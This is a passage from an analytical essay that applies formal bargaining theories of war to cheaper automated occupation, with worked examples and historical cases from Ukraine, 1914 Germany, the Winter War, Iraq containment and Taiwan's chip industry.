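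Knowing more may also have misled Ukrainian officials. Many doubted Western warnings of an imminent attack because they could see that Russia had not done the political groundwork needed to capture their cities.

The same thing can happen in the oil region if A overrates its machines. B knows what the machines can do, so it keeps to the old treaty and treats A's threats as a bluff, but A attacks. If B had known what A believed, it would have conceded, as it does when the machines really work. To avoid war, B therefore has to know both what the machines can do and what A thinks they can do.

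Russia's wrong estimate of the cost of control is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the war in Ukraine. American and British intelligence had obtained the invasion plan beforehand, so Russia's intentions were not entirely hidden. Ukraine also had good reason to think that concessions would not bring peace. Watling and Reynolds argue that Russia would have used limited autonomy for the eastern regions to gain increasing influence over the Ukrainian state. Russia expected to lose influence as Ukraine's army and its ties to the West grew stronger. Both concerns involve a commitment problem and would have existed even if Russia had estimated the cost of control correctly. Because Russia underestimated that cost, invasion seemed an acceptable way to address them.

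### Doubts about people and doubts about machines

Automation could make a mistake like Russia's less damaging to the occupier. An occupier that needs 8 percent of the population to collaborate has to predict how millions of people will behave after an invasion. If machines do most of the guarding and production, the occupier needs fewer collaborators and loses less if it misjudges the population.

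But it then has to predict how well the machines will work on a population trying to defeat them. Trials at home are of limited help, and the people who run them may have reasons to report success. According to Watling and his co-authors, Russia's special services had orders to prepare an occupation on a timetable, not to judge whether it would work. A security ministry that has spent years on an automated system could be in a similar position.

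The attacker's engineers would probably know more about the system than the defender does, which reverses the situation in Ukraine. Suppose now that B makes the offer and is unsure of A's cost of war. If that cost is between 0.10 and 0.40, and B's own cost is 0.20, B does best to make an offer that A would accept even if its cost were only 0.10, so there is no war.

Suppose machines lower A's cost to somewhere between 0 and 0.30. The average has fallen, but B is as unsure of A's cost as before. By the same method as above, the risk of war rises to 17 percent. If B's own cost also falls, to 0.05, the risk rises to 42 percent. If public trials then showed that A's cost was between 0 and 0.05, B would again offer enough to avoid war in either case. In this game, automation raises the risk of war when it lowers costs faster than it reduces doubt about them. That seems likely in the early years,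 when owners keep their machines secret.

### Why these models cannot predict a particular war

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that if uncertainty causes wars, nobody can reliably predict which crises will end in one. If a visible fact made war more likely, such as the size of an army or the cost of a garrison, both governments could see it too and would adjust their offers to allow for it. The deciding factor between war and peace must therefore be something they could not see.

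Researchers can still identify pairs of states that have something to fight about and the means to fight. But Gartzke thinks predicting which of their crises will become wars may be little better than guessing. He illustrates this with Fearon's $100 game, in which war costs A $20 and B's cost is unknown but no more than $50. He claims that A will demand the most that the average opponent would accept, so war and peace are equally likely.

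That is not right if B's cost is spread evenly. With a maximum of $50, the formula above gives a 30 percent risk of war, and the risk reaches 50 percent only if fighting costs A nothing. This weakens his example more than his argument, because even at 30 percent, B's hidden cost determines whether a particular crisis ends in war.

Gartzke allows that someone with access to the private information could predict a war. In 2022 American and British intelligence had the Russian plan, which was more useful for predicting the invasion than any general theory about occupation costs. The theory predicts only how often war should happen across many similar crises. If cheaper control raised the risk from 25 to 44 percent, there would be about 19 more wars in every 100 crises, but nobody could tell which 19 crises would otherwise have ended peacefully.

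The argument applies only to wars that come from uncertainty. Gartzke thinks commitment problems rarely cause wars, because a war to stop a rival's rise has to continue until one side can no longer fight, and the expected cost of such a war should make both sides more willing to settle. Powell's account of Britain and Hitler suggests that he gives commitment problems a much larger role. If he is right, some wars should be easier to predict, since governments and outside observers can often see that a rival is growing stronger.

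## Germany in 1914 and Finland in 1939: war over future power

Two governments can agree on all the facts and still go to war if one of them is growing stronger. The declining state may start a preventive war to avoid the terms it would have to accept later. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. When occupation costs are low, a much smaller change in power is enough to cause such a war.

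### A promise the stronger state would break

At an earlier time in the oil region example, A is the weaker state. Its chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year, but both states know that it will be 0.6 from next year on. The power shift, D, is therefore 0.3.

Before automation, war wastes 0.40 of the region's value. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the income. B waits because it can then get as much as 0.64, since A will accept no less than 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36.

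After both states automate control, war wastes only 0.13, so attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.609 to B. B attacks because A will accept no less than 0.522 next year, which would leave B with at most 0.478.

A would like to prevent a war this year, because it would get only 0.261 from one. If A could promise to take 0.35 every year forever, B would keep 0.65, and both states would be better off than in a war. But next year A could get 0.522 by fighting, so it would break the promise, and B knows this. Before it becomes strong, A can hand over only this year's income. At a discount factor of 0.95, that raises B's value of waiting to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.478 = 0.504, which is still less than the 0.609 B can get by fighting now.

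Powell gives the general condition. Let MA and MB be what each state can secure by fighting now, let MA′ be what A can secure by fighting next period, and let T be the total value of the good over time. With discount factor δ, war is certain if

δMA′ − MA > T − (MA + MB)

The left side measures how much the rising state gains in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two states save by not fighting. Expressed as shares of the yearly income, MA is p(1 − d), MA′ is (p + D)(1 − d) and MB is (1 − p)(1 − d). For very patient states, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes

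D(1 − d) > d, or D > d/(1 − d)

| Total war loss, d | Power shift that makes war certain | A's chance must rise from 0.30 to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

With a loss of 0.40, A would have to go from probable loser to almost certain winner in a single step, but when automation cuts the loss to 0.13, a rise of 15 percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough. In this example, automation narrows the bargaining range by about two thirds and reduces the necessary power shift by more than three quarters.

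### Slow rises and hard bargains

The shift also has to be fast to cause war. Suppose A's chance rises by 0.03 a year and takes ten years to reach 0.6. A can now leave B the whole oil income during those ten years and take 0.522 a year afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth about 0.69 to B, more than the 0.609 it would get from attacking. A has no reason to break the deal early, because fighting would never give it more than waiting during those ten years. A sudden rise, such as some people expect from advanced AI, would not leave A time to pay B in advance like this.

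Powell's threshold assumes that B can hold A, the rising state, to the least A will accept. War is still possible below the threshold if A can instead make take-it-or-leave-it demands once it is strong, because A will then leave B only what B would get from a war at that point. Before automation, that is 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24, so B would rather attack now for 0.42, even though occupation is expensive. If the two states split the surplus evenly, B gets 0.44 and waits.

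In Fearon's version of preventive war, the rising state, A, makes the demands, and war has only a one-off cost. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of two years' income, the declining state, B, will attack if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.30 to just over 0.32. If real states behaved like this, almost any growth in a rival's power would lead to war. Since power shifts constantly and wars are rare, rising states must usually bargain less harshly, or wars must have lasting costs. An expensive occupation is one such cost, and automation would remove much of it.

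A rising state can also limit its growth or share it. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected gains too, and allowing them some reduced their incentive to attack. In the oil region, A would not have to give up any of its rise before automation to keep war from being certain. After automation, it would have to give up about half, and B would have to be able to verify that it had.

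### When only one state has automated

Powell does not work out his condition for states that lose different shares of the prize, but it extends to them by the same steps. Let d1 be the share lost if the rising state wins and d2 the share lost if the declining state wins. The rising state's gain in power is then D(1 − d1), and the surplus is the average loss, weighted by each side's present chance of winning. Patient states are certain to fight if

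D(1 − d1) > p × d1 + (1 − p) × d2

With p and D both at 0.3, and automation cutting a state's loss from 0.40 to 0.13, the four cases are as follows.

| Who has automated control | Gain in A's power | Surplus | Value to B of attacking now | Most B can keep by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| A, the rising state | 0.261 | 0.319 | 0.42 | 0.478 |
| B, the declining state | 0.18 | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
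| Both | 0.261 | 0.13 | 0.609 | 0.478 |

In this example, war is certain if both states automate, but peace remains possible if only one does. B's machines raise the value of winning now, and A's machines raise what A can demand later, so both increase B's incentive to attack.

The two middle cases are close to the threshold for war. If A's chance were about to rise by 0.37 instead of 0.30, automation by either state alone would be enough to cause war. In the third row, B's choice depends on its own machines today and A's machines next year. If B has automated and expects A to do so soon, B is already in the position shown in the last row.

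However, the prospect of A's machines cannot make war certain unless A's chance of winning also improves. If that chance stays at p, automation increases A's power by p times the fall in d1. This increase can never be larger than the surplus, which already includes p × d1.

### Germany's fear of Russia

In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. According to Fearon, a state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not expect an attack, because even a stronger rival would suffer losses in a war. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and the Near East, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Austrian and German leaders worried that Russian support for the Slavs would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within.

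Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans in return for peace would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Compliance would have been hard to monitor. And once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one even if it did not want to conquer Austria.

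But fear of Russia's growth was probably not enough to cause the war. Fearon relies here on the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that German leaders were willing to run a serious risk of war with Russia but seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. A government determined to fight a preventive war would not have hoped for that. Levy also argues that preventive motives are rarely sufficient for war. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to take risks, and that other causes, such as private information, helped turn the risk into a war.

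Another reason for caution is that Russia's power was growing over years, which under the model should have left some time for concessions in advance. But the model does not account for the possibility that Austria-Hungary might not have survived long enough to benefit from them.

It is also unclear how much the cost of occupation mattered to Germany. To stop Russia's rise, it had to defeat the Russian army but did not have to govern the Russian people. In Powell's model, though, victory is permanent, while a real enemy can rebuild after the victor withdraws. If B wins the oil region but A recovers and retakes it ten years later, B gets only about 40 percent of what permanent possession would be worth, again at a discount factor of 0.95. To get the rest, B has to hold the region or keep A weak. A lower cost of occupation would make preventive war more attractive by making its results last.

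Occupation mattered more to Hitler's plans than to those of Germany's leaders in 1914. Powell describes a November 1937 conference at which Hitler predicted that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945. He intended to win "living space" by then at the latest. Like the leaders of 1914, he expected time to turn against Germany, but he wanted land for Germany to keep and rule, so he would gain less from war if that land was expensive to control.

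### The advantage of striking first

An advantage for the side that attacks can cause war in the same way as a shift in power over time. Let A's chance of winning be p + f if it attacks and p − f if B attacks. If A decides to negotiate, it gives B the opportunity to strike, and A's chance may fall by 2f. Powell shows that this quantity takes the place of D, so patient states cannot keep the peace if

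2f(1 − d) > d

The thresholds in the first table therefore apply here too. If the two sides are evenly matched and d is 0.40, the range of deals that neither side would break by attacking disappears only when each expects to win 83 percent of the time if it attacks and 17 percent if it is attacked. If d is 0.13, about 57 and 43 percent are enough. A smaller advantage narrows the range without eliminating it. An advantage of 0.10 cuts it from 0.40 to 0.34 before automation, and from 0.13 to about 0.04 afterwards.

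Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war directly. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before July. Even during the crisis, they did not worry much about striking first until late, and they saw political disadvantages in being the aggressor. He thinks it more likely that the supposed advantage narrowed the range of workable deals, so that a few threatening steps were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war.

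Automated control could increase the first-strike advantage as well as lower d. A state that holds territory mainly with machines may be vulnerable to a surprise attack, as Israel was at the Gaza barrier. Its rival then has more to gain from attacking first, and the state has more reason to attack before its rival does.

### Leaders who fight to stay in office

Power can also shift inside a state. Powell describes a government that has to share the country's income with a rival faction to prevent a coup or civil war. If victory would help the government stay in office, it may prefer a war to a peaceful settlement that would be better for the country.

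Suppose A's government must give its rivals 20 percent of whatever A receives, and whoever holds office keeps the other 80 percent. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and in peacetime its government has an even chance of keeping power. When d is 0.40, the government will accept some deal that B would offer, even if victory would guarantee it stayed in office. When d is 0.13, it will reject every such deal if victory would raise its chance of staying in office above about 71 percent.

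The rival faction would also gain from avoiding the war, so it might promise the current leaders a generous share if it later took power. But once in office, it would have no reason to keep that promise, so the two factions could not make a deal, even though the two states could have.

### Finland's islands

In 1939 the Soviet Union's demands on Finland included some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon reports that Stalin seems to have thought them necessary for defending Leningrad in a European war. The Finnish government refused, partly because it believed Stalin, who had just imposed his programme on the Baltic states, would use the islands to press for more. The result was the Winter War, which Fearon says both sides had clearly wished to avoid.

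In the Finnish case, the concession itself would have changed the balance of power. Finland might have given up the islands if it had been sure Stalin would demand nothing more, but he had no way to guarantee that. Fearon says only that this problem "may have led or contributed" to the war.

The Finnish case is hard to fit to Powell's threshold. If the Soviet Union's chance of winning was already 0.9, it could rise by no more than 0.1, and a shift that small makes war certain only if d is below about 0.09. Gaining a few islands would probably have raised the Soviet chance by much less than 0.1. The commitment problem is a more convincing explanation if Finland expected Stalin to take everything he could each time his position improved, because even a small shift would then be enough to cause war.

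Fearon also suggests that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show others that it is hard to subjugate. It may also hope, rationally or not, that other great powers will help. He thinks private information made Finland's negotiations with Stalin more difficult, too.

### Taking land a slice at a time

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that giving up land that makes a rival stronger may lead to further concessions but need not lead to war. In the model, A takes some territory each year, and B either accepts the loss or fights. A's chance of winning depends on how much land it held the year before. If small transfers of land cause only small changes in these odds, A can always take an amount small enough that B would rather lose it than fight.

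In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Suppose a war costs B two years' income and the discount factor is 0.95. If land had no effect on military power, B would let A take an extra 0.10 of the land at once. Because land does affect power, B will tolerate a loss of only 0.005 a year. A therefore needs 20 years to gain that same 0.10, and a century to go from half the land to all of it. B resists each concession much harder because losing land also weakens it later, but it still eventually loses all its land without a war.

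The peaceful result fails when a small piece of land, as a mountain pass, a river line or the Golan Heights might, greatly improves its holder's odds of winning. Suppose A is strong enough to prefer war to the current border, but would accept a slightly better one that includes this land. B would rather fight than give up the land, because A would use it to demand much more. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in the odds can cause war if the states are patient enough.

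This result would be alarming, since most borders have a river or ridge nearby. Powell replies that it depends on treating war as a one-off cost, which hardly matters to very patient states. If war instead destroys a lasting share d of the benefits, and the side that has to make concessions also makes the offers, the jump in the chance of winning must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war. He considers a jump that large less plausible. If d is 0.40, he is surely right, because few hills can raise an army's chance of winning by 67 percentage points. If d is 0.13, the jump must be at least 15 points, which a strategic ridge might provide. If the dissatisfied side makes the offers, as Stalin did, Powell finds that any jump can still be enough to cause war.

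### Does cheap control turn land into power faster?

A ridge or an island gives its owner a military advantage as soon as troops and guns arrive. Few people live there, so better surveillance and administration add almost nothing to its value. Automated control would not have made the islands in the Gulf of Finland more useful to Stalin.

Lower occupation costs matter more for land whose value lies in its people, factories or mines. A conqueror that needs a large garrison may be weaker for years after its victory, so its neighbours have less to fear. If machines can guard the territory and run its industry, the conqueror can use the output for its next war and keep its soldiers free to fight. Germany did this in occupied France without machines, because French officials collected the money it took. Automation could let a conqueror do the same where local officials refuse to help.

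How much B will give up at one time depends on how quickly land can be turned into military power. In the simple version of Fearon's model, B will give up a slice of at most 0.10 × (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor over the time this takes.

| Time needed to turn land into power | Largest slice B will accept |
|---|---|
| Land never adds to power | 0.10 |
| Ten years | 0.04 |
| One year | 0.005 |
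| One month | 0.0004 |

If A can use new land within a month, B will give up very little at a time. This causes no problem if A can take a few fields at a time. But real concessions usually come in larger units, such as a district or a port, and B may refuse to hand over even the smallest one. Fearon shows that the border then stays where it is if A prefers that to war, and that war follows if A does not.

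The amount of power that land provides matters as well as the speed. Let b measure how strongly a change in territory affects the odds of winning, with b = 1 in the simple case above. When b is less than 1, A's demands eventually stop at a stable border. With the same war cost and discount factor, A ends up with 70% of the land if b is 0.5 and 90% if b is 0.75. If b is 0.8 or higher, B can lose all its land. Machines that let a conqueror get more out of each province would raise b, so a weak state could disappear through a series of peaceful concessions.

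### Testing the commitment problem in a laboratory

The effects of commitment problems and private information are hard to separate in historical cases, because most crises involve both. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2017) therefore used laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each on how often players fought. The commitment problem made fighting much more frequent, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

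These results count against Gartzke's view that commitment problems rarely cause wars. They are weaker evidence about private information, because it may still matter when power is stable and because an experiment can fail to detect a real effect. The players also risked only a few dollars. The models depend on the pattern of payoffs rather than their size, but leaders who fear for their country may behave differently. To check the experiment's realism, Quek also examined how Japan's leaders made decisions just before the Pacific War.

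A similar experiment could test the effect of lower occupation costs by keeping the power shift fixed and varying how much of the prize a conflict destroys. With a shift of 0.3 and patient players, Powell's condition predicts that peace becomes impossible if conflict destroys less than about 23 percent of the prize.

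## The Soviet Union in 1953 and Iraq after 1991: when armed peace costs more than war

In the models discussed so far, peace costs nothing, but real states pay for armies every year to make sure their neighbours keep to a settlement. If those armies cost more than a war would, two states may fight even though neither is growing stronger and each knows all it needs to know about the other.

In 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower worried about the cost of armed peace. In a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, which Powell quotes, he wrote that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to hurt the enemy more than the enemy could hurt it. He apparently believed this would deter the Soviet Union, but wrote that the cost of keeping it up indefinitely would either "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".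 The United States might then have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could find.

The letter shows that a president took the argument seriously, but no such war followed. One reason may be that war would also have been expensive. Victory would have ended the need for deterrence only if the Soviet Union stayed defeated. Occupying a country of roughly 190 million people, at 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, would have taken about 3.8 million personnel.

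### When two armies cost more than a war

Suppose the two states in the oil region spend shares a1 and a2 of its yearly value on arms, only to deter each other. Peace leaves them 1 − a1 − a2 to enjoy. War wastes d, but the winner has nobody left to deter and can disband its army, so war leaves 1 − d. Whatever the odds of victory, what the two states expect from war adds up to 1 − d. Peace can satisfy both only if

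1 − a1 − a2 ≥ 1 − d, or a1 + a2 ≤ d

The bargaining range is now d − (a1 + a2) wide. If each state spends 0.08 on arms, the range before automation is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. A needs at least 0.44 of the oil to have 0.36 left after paying for its arms, and B will concede up to 0.68. After both states automate control, A needs 0.602 and B will concede at most 0.572. No deal can satisfy both, although fighting still wastes 0.10 and A's chance of winning is 0.6 every year.

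With these numbers, the occupation loss has to fall from 0.30 to below 0.06 before peace fails. A saving of a sixth, the most estimated for today's technology, would leave a bargaining range of about 0.19. But states pay for arms every year, as they do for a garrison, so very patient states will fight once the two armies together cost more per year than the occupation would.

Powell's full condition also includes the disadvantage of being on the defensive. A state that plans to attack can arm for war while its rival is still armed at its peacetime level. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.65 if A attacks this way and 0.55 if B does. Peace then fails once the occupation loss falls below about 0.14, just under half its starting level.

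The two states could avoid this outcome by disarming. If each halved its military spending, a bargaining range of 0.05 would exist even after automation. Powell treats this as a commitment problem because neither state can trust the other to stay disarmed.

In the example, war leaves the two states a total of 0.87 and armed peace leaves them 0.84, so together they gain by fighting. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) concludes from this kind of model that outsiders who prevent such a war by making it more expensive, for instance with sanctions, may leave both states worse off unless they also make peace cheaper. This calculation counts only the two governments' gains and losses, and includes the people of the oil region only as an expense.

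### What victory has to achieve

The condition assumes that the winner can disarm, but most armies deter more than one rival. If half of each state's spending is meant to deter other countries, the winner still has to pay 0.04, and victory saves 0.12 instead of 0.16. That is slightly less than the 0.13 lost in war, so a very narrow bargaining range remains. If the conquest frightens other states into arming, the winner may save nothing.

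It also assumes that the loser never becomes a threat again. If the loser rebuilds its army after ten years, the saving on arms is worth only about 0.06 a year at a discount factor of 0.95, even if the winner keeps the oil. As in a preventive war, low occupation costs help victory last. The loser need not disappear altogether, though. The economists Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe earlier models in which arming prevents war in the short run but peace can fail in the long run, particularly when the winner gains an advantage in any future conflict, the extreme case being the rival's elimination.

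The arms levels in the example are also fixed, but real governments would change them as conquest became more attractive. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that choose how much to arm. When one state starts to value territory more, the other tends to arm more, at least if the two also compete over other issues and choose their arms at the same time. Lower occupation costs raise the value of conquered territory, so they should have a similar effect. The extra arms may deter an attack, but they add nothing to what the states can divide, and each increase makes peace worth less.

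Suppose automation cuts d only to 0.20. If each state spends 0.08 on arms, a bargaining range of 0.04 remains. If each responds to the greater danger by spending 0.11, arms cost 0.22 in total, which is more than d, and no range remains.

In another paper on arming, Fearon finds that states fight at the outset if building up to stable deterrence would not be worth the cost. If a state departs from the expected build-up, an earlier departure carries a greater risk of conflict. Bressler and colleagues, who extend Fearon's 2018 model, argue that a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

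### Twelve years of containing Iraq

Theorists had known for years that the cost of arming could cause a war in a model. Coe, who later co-wrote *Crude Calculations*, wanted to show that it had caused a real war, and chose the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as his case.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies tried to contain Iraq with economic sanctions, weapons inspections, naval patrols and no-fly zones. In Coe's model, the United States decides each period whether to pay for containment, and then either attacks or proposes a settlement. Iraq accepts the proposal or fights, and decides whether to work on nuclear weapons. Containment makes that work less likely to succeed and easier to detect. It also makes a later war less costly for the United States and easier to win.

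Coe fits the model to Iraq with four assumptions:

- Iraq would rather wait for nuclear weapons than fight without them.
- The United States would rather fight than let Iraq pursue them freely.
- Without containment, Iraq would cheat on any deal, because it would probably succeed before anyone caught it.
- Containment works so well that Iraq has little to gain from trying.

War then happens if and only if containment costs the two countries more in total than war would. The possible shift in power is the same problem that causes preventive wars, but here costly containment can hold it off. Coe supports the assumptions with evidence, such as a 2002 American intelligence estimate that Iraq was still five to seven years from a nuclear weapon. He lists the costs of containment and war under the same six headings and judges how each changed between 1991 and 2003, but he does not put a number on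 every cost.

| Kind of cost | Containment | Trend | War | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Forces in the region, no-fly zones, air strikes | Up | Invasion, occupation, casualties | Down |
| Economic | Lost trade and oil, Iraq's shrinking economy | Up | Dearer oil, destruction, rebuilding Iraq | Down |
| Humanitarian | Poverty and repression in Iraq | Up | Civilian suffering, possible conflict after the war | Down |
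| Diplomatic | Holding the sanctions coalition together | Up | Winning support for war and reconstruction | Flat |
| Political | Unpopular sanctions, bases in hostile areas | Up | More Iranian influence, anger among Muslims | Up |
| Security | Iraqi support for terrorism | Up | A wider war, a training ground for terrorists | Down |

Containment became more costly partly because Iraq learned to divide the countries enforcing it. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, Iraq could choose who bought its oil, and it used the contracts to win over France, Russia and China. Neighbouring countries began smuggling. The Bush administration twice failed to get tighter "smart sanctions" through the Security Council. Waiting for a coup had also become less promising, because by 1996 the regime had broken or expelled every opposition group the CIA supported. Coe thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 then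 made the American public willing to accept a war that many officials already wanted.

Both countries' costs count in Coe's condition only if Iraq would do at least as well in a war as under containment without concessions. That assumption is doubtful, because Coe also argues that Saddam Hussein would do anything to preserve his regime and would never choose a war he was almost certain to lose. If so, Saddam would have accepted containment on nearly any terms, and the decision depended mainly on what containment and war would cost the United States.

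### What Americans expected the occupation to cost

Coe includes occupation and reconstruction in the cost of war. In his model, an American victory ends the dispute because the United States then governs Iraq itself or installs leaders who want similar things. War is therefore cheaper only if setting up that government is cheap enough.

*War in Iraq versus Containment* (Davis, Murphy and Topel 2006) estimates the American side of this comparison, using what people knew or could have known in early 2003. Containment required about 28,000 troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft, at a cost of roughly $14.5 billion a year. At a 2 percent discount rate, the present value of paying that forever is $725 billion. The paper's basic estimate is lower, at nearly $300 billion, because it allows for the chance that the regime would stop being dangerous. The estimate rises to between $350 billion and $700 billion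 once it includes risks such as a later war or a major terrorist attack.

Views held before the invasion implied that the war would cost between $100 billion and $870 billion. Except in the optimistic scenarios, the military cost of occupation was more than half of the total. A study by an American academy's Committee on International Security Studies, reported by Global Policy Forum, estimated that the fighting would cost $50–140 billion and that occupation and peacekeeping would cost $75–500 billion. Most of the uncertainty about the cost of war therefore came from the occupation.

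The Congressional Budget Office expected occupation to cost $17–45 billion a year, or about $250,000 per peacekeeper, according to the economist William Nordhaus in The New York Review of Books. Those figures imply a force of 68,000 to 180,000. Under Quinlivan's rule, the force would need 500,000 peacekeepers, who would cost $125 billion a year at the same rate, more than eight times as much as containment.

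Even by the official estimate, occupying Iraq would cost more per year than containing it, so war could save money only if the occupation ended fairly soon and containment would otherwise have gone on for a long time. But if automation cut the cost of occupation tenfold, to between $1.7 billion and $4.5 billion a year, the United States could stay indefinitely for less than a third of the cost of containment. It would save at least $10 billion a year, which, ignoring interest, would pay for $140 billion of fighting within 14 years.

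### Other explanations for the war

These estimates do not show that containment had become more expensive than war. Their ranges overlap almost completely, and they leave out diplomatic and political costs, which Coe considers just as real. He replies that the decision depended on what leaders believed. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to refute, because almost any decision to invade could then count as evidence that leaders thought war was cheaper. He calls his own evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

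Davis and his co-authors also leave out the war's effects on oil prices and on America's relations with other countries. They expected fewer Iraqis to die after an invasion than under continued containment, which they thought would cause 10,000 to 30,000 premature deaths a year. But they conceded that a long civil war could prove them wrong, and Iraq was sliding into one when their paper appeared in March 2006.

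Other scholars explain the war without the cost of containment. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro describe it as a preventive war based on a mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not attack it because it could do great damage with conventional weapons and because its getting nuclear weapons would have had less effect. Lake, who stresses Iraq's inability to make credible promises, replied there that the two sides agree far more than they disagree. The expected cost of war matters in Debs and Monteiro's explanation too, so cheaper occupation would make a mistaken preventive war more likely even if Coe is wrong about containment.

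Coe objects that doubts about Iraq's weapons and promises had existed since 1991. In the early 1990s, inspectors caught Iraq hiding weapons equipment and the United States had broad support for air strikes, but it did not invade. By early 2003, Iraq was cooperating with inspectors more fully than it had in years, yet the United States invaded. Coe says a government that wanted to stop paying for containment would have had little interest in what the inspectors found.

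A government that wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons would have had little interest either. Stieb (2019), in *The Regime Change Consensus*, looks for the cause in American politics between 1990 and 2003. If politicians had already decided that Saddam had to be removed, they would have seen any policy that left him in power as a failure, however little it cost. Coe himself notes that people who had publicly called for a war to remove Saddam held high posts in the Bush administration. Rising costs probably made containment harder to defend, but the evidence does not show that they were the main reason for the invasion.

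### Would machines also make deterrence cheaper?

Automation can end an armed peace only if it lowers the cost of war by more than it lowers the cost of deterrence. In the oil region, d falls to 0.13 while the two armies cost 0.16. If machines also cut the cost of arms by about a fifth, a deal is possible again. More patient states would need a much larger cut.

| Discount factor | Total war loss after automation | Cut in arms costs needed for a deal |
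|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.43 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 69% |

Cheaper weapons don't necessarily make deterrence cheaper. If the price of a drone halves for both states, each can buy twice as many for the same money, but neither is safer. A conquered population usually cannot match its occupier's purchases, so the cost of controlling it could fall while military budgets stay the same. Fearon's 2018 model suggests that budgets may even rise as territory becomes more valuable to a conqueror.

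Deterrence would become cheaper if the new machines helped defenders more than attackers. A state that can stop an invasion with mines and small drones does not have to match its neighbour's spending. Better monitoring could also help by letting states verify that a rival had disarmed or was not building a bomb. In Iraq, it might have let the United States watch weapons sites with fewer ships and aircraft. It would have done much less to ease the diplomatic problem of maintaining sanctions, because France, Russia and China would still have stood to profit if they lapsed.

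## Taiwan: a prize that fighting could destroy

Fighting over the invented oil region wastes only 0.10 of its value, so the bargaining range is narrow once occupation costs are low. Taiwan would be much easier to ruin. It makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the processors in phones, computers and AI data centres. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Even if machines let China govern 23 million unwilling people at almost no cost, the fighting could wreck the chip industry, its owners could sabotage it, the United States could retaliate, and other countries could punish China afterwards.

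### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. Output would fall by 23 percent in South Korea, 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States. China's loss would be about $2 trillion, more than twice what Taiwan produces in a year. The estimate assumes that factories cut production in line with the shortage of chips, since one missing part can stop a whole production line. Stockpiles of chips could reduce the losses. The estimate also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the Chinese or American homeland. Escalation could make the losses far larger.

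Bloomberg Economics assumes, based on other modern wars, that Taiwan's own output would fall by 40 percent. That figure covers a single year, while the fighting loss, w, measures the share of the island's long-run value that is destroyed. If output recovered steadily over ten years, w would be only about 0.10 at a discount factor of 0.95. For w to reach 0.40, much of the damage would have to be permanent.

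The chip industry is probably the part least likely to recover. Suppose it makes up half of what Taiwan is worth to a conqueror, and that a war would permanently destroy 70 percent of it and 10 percent of everything else. These shares are illustrative. The fighting loss is then

w = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40

If machines cut the occupation loss to 0.03, the total war loss, d, is 0.43. The threshold for preventive war is then 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75, and war is certain only if the shift in power exceeds it. China would have to expect its chance of winning to drop from, say, 0.85 to below 0.10 in one step. An American defence treaty with Taiwan might suddenly reduce China's chances, but hardly by that much. The military balance has also been moving in China's favour, which gives Beijing a reason to wait.

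Falling occupation costs still narrow the bargaining range, from 0.70 to 0.43, but it remains wider than the oil region's range was before either state automated.

### Why a conqueror might not be able to restart the plants

A few thousand foreign technicians can run an oilfield, but a chip plant needs continual help from several countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and silicon wafers, and American firms supply other essential tools. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, said that an invasion would make its plants inoperable because they depended on constant contact with these suppliers. TSMC had a motive to say this, since the warning might discourage an attack, but its plants do depend on these suppliers.

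An invasion could stop production even if China tried to spare the plants. Bloomberg Economics points out that many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic centres, so even precise strikes might damage factories. Cyberattacks could cut off power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. If China later took control of the industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island, which would cut the plants off from American parts and servicing.

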